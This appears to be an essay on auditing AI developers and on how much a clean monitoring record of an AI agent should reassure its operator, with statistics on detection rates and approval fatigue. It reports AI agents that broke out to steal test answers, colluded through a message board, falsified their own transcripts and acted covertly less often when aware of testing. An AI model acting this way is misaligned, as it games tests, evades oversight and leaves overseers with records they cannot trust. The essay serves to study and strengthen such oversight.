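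In a financial audit, a client that withholds important evidence can expect a qualified opinion or no opinion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors of AI companies should likewise draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason. This would give developers a reason other than goodwill to open their records.

### Four proposed levels

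Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that build the most capable models. The cost figures are loose estimates.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with its chain of thought; selected documents; key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
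| AAL-2, moderate | Months or more | Partial access to the model's internals; samples of training and test logs; records of decisions and past incidents; staff from several departments | Problems in anything not sampled; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring or involves several parties | Several million dollars a year |
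| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout; checks on the hardware; inspections at short notice by several separate teams | Evasion techniques that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. An AAL-1 auditor accepts much of what the company says without checking it, and they acknowledge that some professions would not call this an audit. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, though they thought heavy investment might make them possible in 2027. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, so they have an interest in demand for them. However, the paper spells out what each level fails to detect, which is some evidence that it was not written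 just to promote audits.

The August investigation doesn't fit neatly into any of the levels. Its length and reliance on data selected by the company put it near AAL-1, but it had richer transcripts than that level requires. It also raises doubt about the estimated costs, because Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of computing on OpenAI's models in six days, which is within the estimate for an entire AAL-1 audit. Examining what thousands of agents did may cost far more than testing what one model can do.

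A more basic difficulty is that the levels rank audits largely by how well they would withstand deception by the company. At AAL-2, the auditor assumes that the company isn't deceiving her. For covert action by agents, this assumption isn't enough, because an honest company can unknowingly hand over a false record. OpenAI supplied the transcripts that contained false entries, but there was no suggestion that its staff had written those entries. An auditor of agents therefore has to ask who or what could have altered each record, even when she trusts everyone she interviews. A second record that the agent could not have changed may help her more than greater access to the company's meetings.

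None of these levels is designed for the wholesaler, which will never audit its model provider but could read an auditor's report. Some leading developers already commission conventional security audits, such as SOC 2, which examine how a service company protects its systems and data. A good SOC 2 report would give the wholesaler reason to trust the provider with its invoices, but it would not show how the agent behaves when a supplier threatens to halt deliveries.

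An audit conclusion should also state the conditions it rests on, such as the model version and safety settings, and lapse when they change, as Brundage and colleagues propose. Conclusions about controls outside the agent therefore last longer than conclusions about the agent itself. For the wholesaler's accountant, a new model behind the agent could undermine any conclusion about how reliably the agent reports its own mistakes, but would have little effect on conclusions about the bank's hold on large transfers, which works the same way whatever the agent does.

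### Duties and promises

Outside scrutiny of AI developers is still largely voluntary. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring it. Companies that sign the code commit to having independent outsiders evaluate their models when they can find qualified ones, and signing makes it easier to show that they comply with the AI Act. Brundage and colleagues noted in January 2026 that Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed.

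California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also take reports of misconduct by them. Registration would help a buyer find out who an auditor is, but it would not oblige anyone to hire one.

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. A promise to have an external auditor can also mean anything from a few weeks of reading company documents to years of access to every system.

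Earlier that month, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had committed his company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who stay for months can follow up suspicions they would have to drop on a six-day visit, and see how staff respond to an alert as well as what the procedure requires. But they may come to identify with the staff they work beside. Professional auditors try to limit this by rotating people and requiring a waiting period before anyone moves between auditor and client.

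Short placements have already produced results. One METR employee and one from Redwood spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, according to a 22 October entry in *Updates*, METR's list of its publications. METR also published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. A reviewer of a risk report can judge whether the company's argument holds together, while a tester inside the company can discover that a control described in the argument doesn't work.

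How much embedded evaluators add will depend on terms like those OpenAI set in August. The evaluators would need to choose their own questions, take data from the source systems without asking for each file, and be able to say publicly when a company has refused them something. Developers have a legitimate concern about confidentiality. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public AI models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Evaluators can reduce the risk by working on the developer's premises and using its equipment, as Wijk and colleagues did.

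### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor's fee should not depend on her findings, but that alone doesn't make her independent, because she may want the client to hire her again. Brundage and colleagues point to the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when competition for clients led some auditors to rubber-stamp. Other professions treat an auditor as too dependent on a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of her fees. AI auditors would find that limit hard to meet because there are only a handful of large developers. Many people with the right expertise own shares in those developers. Brundage and colleagues would bar them from leading an audit but let them assist if they disclose their shares.

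METR avoids the problem of fees by not charging for its assessments. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and it has promised to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest it can't remove. In August it accepted computing credits from OpenAI but no payment. However, the pressure its investigators described came from their need for access, which donations can't buy. If a developer can withdraw that access, an organisation funded by grants is in much the same position as one funded by fees.

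Who chooses the auditor therefore matters at least as much as who pays. Good experimental evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution. In a trial that Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013, some factories were instead randomly assigned an auditor, who was paid a fixed rate from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit. The trial changed several things at once, so we can't tell which mattered most, and measuring smoke is much simpler than assessing an AI company. But it shows that letting companies choose and pay their own auditors can badly distort even a simple measurement.

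Brundage and colleagues list several ways to make auditors more independent of the companies they examine, including having them paid by insurers, large customers, a regulator-run fund or an industry levy. They do not recommend one because there is little evidence about which works best. They see particular promise in insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk.

This could be a simple change for the wholesaler. If the insurer chooses and pays the accountant, she loses nothing by reporting that the bank released three transfers without confirmation. The insurer will want to know about failures that could lead to a claim, such as payments to fraudsters. If the policy doesn't cover a supplier's losses, the insurer will care less about an agent that enters the supplier's system without permission. The supplier would then need an auditor whose scope includes what the agent does to other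 people's systems, but it currently has no say in appointing one.

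## When nothing is found, how much doubt should remain, and does the feeling follow the evidence?

Suppose the monitoring service has read 10,000 sessions of the wholesaler's invoice agent and never raised an alarm. The insurer asks how often the agent might still be exceeding its authority. The clean record is consistent with a rate of zero and with a range of rates above zero.

### The rule of three

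Start with a perfect monitor, which flags every unsanctioned action. Let p be the chance that a session contains such an action, and assume that the sessions are independent. The chance that one session is clean is 1 − p, so the chance that all n sessions are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. The highest value they can't reject is the solution of:

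(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

For 10,000 clean sessions, the upper bound is 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this rule to doctors in "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" (1983). *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication with a procedure, but only for samples of more than 30 patients. At 30 patients, the rule gives 10% and the exact formula gives 9.5%, so a surgeon with 30 uneventful operations can't exclude a complication rate of nearly one in ten.

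Real monitors miss things. If the monitor's detection rate is r, a session leads to a true alarm with probability r × p. A clean record therefore limits r × p, and the bound on p becomes:

p ≈ 3/(n × r)

| Detection rate | Upper bound on the rate of violations | Violations expected in 10,000 sessions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 3 |
| 0.65, as in the invented pipeline | 0.046% | About 5 |
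| 0.05 | 0.6% | 60 |

If a monitor detects a fraction r of violations and finds none, the 95% upper bound on the expected number of violations is about 3/r, regardless of how many sessions it checked. Checking 100,000 sessions instead of 10,000 would make the bound on the violation rate ten times lower, but with a detection rate of 0.65, the bound on the expected number would still be about five.

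These figures are averages at the highest rate the record allows, and the number of violations that actually happened may differ. If three had happened, a monitor with a detection rate of 0.65 would have missed them all only 4% of the time, so the finance manager can reject three or more violations by the same 5% standard. The insurer still needs the higher figure because it is pricing next year's risk, and the wholesaler may have been lucky so far.

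### A bound is not an estimate

An upper bound is deliberately pessimistic, so treating it as the likely rate causes problems. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the pessimism compounds when someone combines several such bounds, and that comparisons become incoherent. Suppose the wholesaler is choosing between two agents. One has 100 clean sessions, which gives a bound of 3%. The other has 3,000 sessions with three known violations, an observed rate of 0.1%. Someone who compared 3% with 0.1% would conclude that the first agent is thirty times worse, even though it has no known violations and its bound is high only because it has run so few sessions.

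The bound can also lead to bad financial decisions. If the insurer charged €14,000 for each of the three violations that a perfect monitor's clean record allows, the premium might persuade the wholesaler to go back to a clerk who makes more mistakes. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", that is, to state one's existing belief about the risk and then update it.

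The insurer's estimate depends on its starting assumption, even when that assumption is meant to be neutral. If it begins by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, its average estimate after 10,000 clean sessions with a perfect monitor is about 1 in 10,000. If it begins with the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, the average is about 1 in 20,000.

### How far silence should lower a suspicion

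The finance manager may care less about the rate than about whether she has an agent that acts covertly at all. Suppose she initially puts the chance at 10% and believes that a year of monitoring would have a 65% chance of exposing such an agent. Among 1,000 wholesalers in her position, 100 would have a covert agent, and monitoring would expose 65 of these and miss 35. If there are no false alarms, the 900 with honest agents would all have clean records. Of the 935 wholesalers with clean records, 35 would have a covert agent, so a clean year should lower her doubt from 10% to about 3.7%.

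In general, by Bayes' rule:

P(covert, if nothing found) = c × (1 − e) ÷ (c × (1 − e) + 1 − c)

Here c is the initial probability that the agent is covert, and e is the probability that monitoring would have exposed it at some point during the period if it were.

| Initial doubt | Doubt after silence, if e is 0.65 | Doubt after silence, if e is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.35% | 0.95% |
| 10% | 3.7% | 9.5% |
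| 50% | 26% | 49% |

With weak monitoring, a year of finding nothing should hardly change her mind. The table also shows how much her remaining doubt depends on her initial doubt, for which she has little data. Two managers could accept the same evidence and arithmetic and still disagree, because one started with 1% doubt and the other with 50%.

A clean record would be slightly less reassuring if honest agents sometimes triggered false alarms. If a fifth of the honest agents had triggered at least one, only 720 of them would have clean records, and the remaining doubt would be 35 in 755, or 4.6%.

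### What breaks these sums

An agent may behave differently when it expects to be watched. In their 2025 work on scheming, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models acted covertly less often when aware of being tested. If the invoice agent behaves well because its instructions mention a nightly review, the review is useful even though it never finds anything, but the clean record is poor evidence about sessions that nobody reviews. The wholesaler could remove the mention from a random half of the sessions, review all of them, and compare the two halves. The comparison would fail if the agent could infer from other signs that someone reads its work.

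Sessions may also be less independent than they seem. Suppose the agent breaks a rule only when a supplier pressures it in a certain way, and the 10,000 sessions involve just 20 suppliers. Five hundred sessions without a violation mostly repeat one observation if they all involve the same supplier, who doesn't apply that pressure. For estimating what share of suppliers might provoke a violation, the sample size is closer to 20 than to 10,000, and the exact formula for 20 gives an upper bound of 14%. The agents in the July incident were an extreme case because they shared ideas on a message board. If agents can copy one another, they can all start misbehaving at once, even in separate sessions.

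A model update also reduces the sample. If 9,000 of the sessions ran on the old model and 1,000 on the new one, the new model's sessions alone support a bound of 0.3%, even with a perfect monitor. The older sessions still provide some evidence about the new model if the two models are similar, but the manager has to argue that they are.

The detection rate is the hardest quantity to estimate, because the estimate usually comes from constructed tests and observing more sessions doesn't improve it. A clean record limits only the violation rate multiplied by the detection rate. After a million clean sessions, that product is probably below 3 in a million, which could mean that violations are extremely rare or that the monitor almost never detects them. The same ambiguity applies to OpenAI's tens of millions of coding sessions without a real alert at the highest level.

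Suppose the finance manager thinks there is an even chance that her monitor can't detect the kind of covert action her agent would take. If it can, it would expose a covert agent with probability 0.65 each month. Among the 1,000 wholesalers, 50 then have a covert agent that monitoring can never expose. No number of quiet months can rule out those 50, and 900 wholesalers have honest agents, so her doubt can't fall below 50 in 950, or 5.3%. If she had taken the 0.65 as certain and every month as independent, ten quiet months would have reduced her doubt to about 3 in a million. She could use planted violations or an independent record to find out whether the monitor can detect such action, but she couldn't find out from another ten quiet months.

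### Comfort as a product of audit

People rarely do these calculations, and a clean report can reassure them whatever the monitor's detection rate. Since the 1990s, Brian Pentland and other researchers have described auditing as both a way of gathering evidence and a ritual that produces comfort. For *Auditing Stories about Discomfort*, Carrington and Catasus (2007) interviewed twenty senior audit team members about what made them uneasy during an audit. They concluded that auditors become comfortable by deciding that they have relieved enough of their discomforts, and that how much is enough depends on the people involved.

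Such a decision can be reasonable, since no auditor can check everything. But it means that the auditor's comfort depends partly on what her colleagues and client will accept. If her superior is satisfied and the client's finance manager is in a hurry, she may feel comfortable sooner, even though the records are the same.

However, auditors don't find comfort easily. Smith School of Business' *Fear and Auditing* describes a field study of 44 professionals in the French branch of a large audit firm. The researchers saw people biting their nails, sweating and taking pills for stomach ache, and found that they relaxed only at the end. One senior auditor said that, unlike detectives, who at least know there has been a crime, auditors have to investigate without knowing whether there is anything to find. Someone reviewing an agent's clean record doesn't know this either.

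Some of the auditors coped with their fear by using practical experience to work out where problems might be. Others ignored the risks that worried them, hurried through a high-risk area, or applied standard procedures without using judgement. All of these responses can reduce fear, but only using experience also improves the evidence. A reader of the final opinion can't easily tell which one an auditor relied on.

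Michael Power, an accounting professor and former auditor, applied a similar criticism to whole societies. *The Audit Society* (1997) examines the rapid growth of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, from hospitals to universities. A Times Higher Education review of the book, *In checking, we trust*, quotes his remark that this growth "suggests the pathologicality of excessive checking". Power's later paper, *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019), tries to explain why auditing keeps growing despite the criticism. He argues that organisations change themselves so that others can audit them, and that staff who know a measure distorts their work still come to treat it as a fact.

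The wholesaler could do this by adding a box marked "approval checked" to each payment and having the agent tick it. The monthly report would look better once every payment had a tick, but the finance manager would know no more about whether anyone had approved the payments. Power also sees a benefit, because recording a value makes it visible and harder for an organisation to neglect. The box might be worth having if a tick required an entry from the separate approval system.

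This research is about human auditors and institutions, and most of it is interviews, observation and theory. It can't show how much false comfort a clean monitoring report gives someone who runs an AI agent, but it gives a reason to ask what the reviewer did to become comfortable.

### When checking increases distrust

Checking does not always reassure people. In *Repeated checking causes memory distrust* (2003), van den Hout and Kindt had volunteers operate a gas stove in a computer animation. One group then repeatedly checked the stove, while a control group repeatedly checked virtual light bulbs. When both groups were afterwards asked about their latest check of the stove, the stove-checking group remembered it as accurately as the control group, but their memories were less vivid and detailed, and they trusted those memories less. Two experiments with 39 and 40 healthy participants gave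 this result, as did a third with two groups of 20 and no test beforehand.

Later work supports the main finding, with some corrections. *Does repeated checking really cause memory distrust?*, a student thesis from Utrecht University, reports that the widely used computer task was flawed because participants spent noticeably less time on the control condition. In *OCD-like checking in the lab*, Van den Hout, van Dis and colleagues (2019) combined 28 experiments with 1,662 participants. They found that repeated checking greatly reduced memory confidence, vividness and detail, and slightly reduced accuracy. They then built a task in which checking took a similar time in both conditions, and again found a loss of confidence.

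This is only an analogy for a finance manager who keeps reopening the agent's log, because the volunteers had to rely on memory and she can look at the log again. In *Repeated checking causes distrust in memory but not in attention and perception*, Dek, van den Hout and colleagues (2010) found that the distrust did not spread to attention or perception in 70 healthy participants. So there is little reason to expect that rereading a log would make her doubt the words on her screen.

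The analogy is closer when it is applied to her sense of having checked properly. After forty similar evenings, she may no longer remember whether she compared Tuesday's payment with its approval or only glanced at it, and she can't find out by looking at the log again. If she had noted which payments she compared, and with what, she would know without repeating the check. If she reads the same entries in the same way each time, she would miss the same things, so the repetition should not lower her doubt about the agent either.

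### What an approval is worth

Many companies ask a person to approve an agent's actions, partly because approval feels like control. People who supervise a machine that is nearly always right tend to pay less attention, which researchers call complacency. Frequent permission requests also cause approval fatigue.

In data Anthropic published in August 2026, users of its programming agent approved 97% of permission requests, compared with 93% in Anthropic's earlier account. They rejected 39% of the whole plans the agent presented for approval. Users evidently don't approve everything by reflex, and they seem to scrutinise one large decision more closely than hundreds of small ones. Some of the gap must also arise because a plan contains more to disagree with.

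An experiment avoids that difficulty because every participant faced a request they should have refused. A research company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. At some point in each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command that would not have run even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It missed only 6 that a tester had refused, so combining the check with the testers' refusals would have raised the total blocked to 943.

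Anthropic used these results to justify making its automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked in an artificial environment where a bad command could not damage anything of theirs. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. People guarding their own company's bank account might do much better. The drop from 17% to 5% may also overstate the effect of fatigue, if the testers who got through more than 50 requests were the ones who worked fastest and read least. Still, even people who did three times better than 13.6% would miss most dangerous commands.

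Anthropic was more cautious in its earlier account, calling the automated check arguably a step backwards for users who carefully review every action. Both positions may be right, since the August study measured ordinary reviewing, which is probably far from careful. Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

After 50 requests, a tester's approval was about as useful as the weak monitoring in the Bayesian example. If the finance manager's approvals have only a 5% chance of exposing a covert agent, a year without a refusal should lower her doubt from 10% to 9.5%. She may feel far more certain than that because she approved every payment herself.

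Many users turn off even this check, at least in part. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without asking, and that share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off. Users may choose these settings because they trust the agent or only because the requests make them impatient. The settings don't show whether seeing a log or a disclosed error rate would change how likely users think covert action is. An experiment could test this by giving operators the same clean report with different stated detection rates and asking each of them how likely it is that the agent acted covertly. If the answers were much the same for rates of 0.65 and 0.05, the clean result would be reassuring operators regardless of how likely the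 check was to detect covert action.

### When looking should increase concern

Finding nothing should lower doubt only if the investigation could have found something that raised it. In the example with an exposure probability of 0.65, the finance manager has a 6.5% chance of learning that her agent is covert, which would raise her doubt to 100%, and a 93.5% chance of finding nothing, which would lower it to 3.7%. Weighted by their chances, the two results average to the 10% she started with.

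Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outsiders who investigated OpenAI's agents in August 2026, became much more worried. Before starting, she had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately and attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their tests. She later listed five things that surprised her, including the number of agents involved and their goals. Agents had also risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something, often under pressure from other agents.

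She and her colleagues discovered the agents' attempts to manipulate transcripts only on their second-to-last day. If they had stopped earlier, she would have felt calmer despite knowing less. The discovery also gave them reason to put less trust in every check that had relied on those transcripts.

Cotra went further and judged the incident to be more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover, which she thinks would begin inside an AI company. This is her personal opinion and depends on forecasts about future models that no transcript from July could confirm. A more modest reading is that the agents were trying extremely hard to complete their tasks, and that hiding information and recruiting others helped them do it. The facts support concern on either reading but don't show how large the danger is.

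Hindsight can also exaggerate concern. Accident investigators nearly always find warning signs, while the same signs in uneventful cases go unrecorded. To learn whether a message left for another agent predicts trouble, researchers would also have to count such messages in ordinary sessions. The July incident should raise the finance manager's initial doubt, but by less than if she were running those agents on those tests.

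### Whether unease should remain

Some people would treat unease as a reason to seek better evidence, and let it go once they had that evidence. Unresolved worry can lead a company to add checks whose results nobody reads, or to give up a useful agent that causes less harm than the clerk it replaced. An audit will not reassure a worried manager if she can't say what finding would be enough.

The study of French auditors supports keeping some unease. It argues that fear, tempered by confidence, helps auditors stay vigilant, and that confidence without fear is dangerous in that job. A doubt of 3.7% is much smaller than one of 10%, but across 1,000 wholesalers with the same evidence it would still mean about 37 covert agents, so someone who felt no unease at all would be more certain than the evidence justifies.

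The case for keeping some unease is stronger if it leads to something other than rereading the same records. *Phenomenological validity of an OCD memory model* (2003) argues that for patients who check compulsively, wanting certainty may be quite normal, and the trouble starts when they fight distrust by checking again. If the finance manager worries that the agent pays invoices without a genuine order, her accountant can test a sample. If she worries about what it promises suppliers by email, she can't find out from the payment log. She could ask a few suppliers for their copies of the correspondence, or stop the agent from agreeing prices until she has some evidence about how it negotiates.
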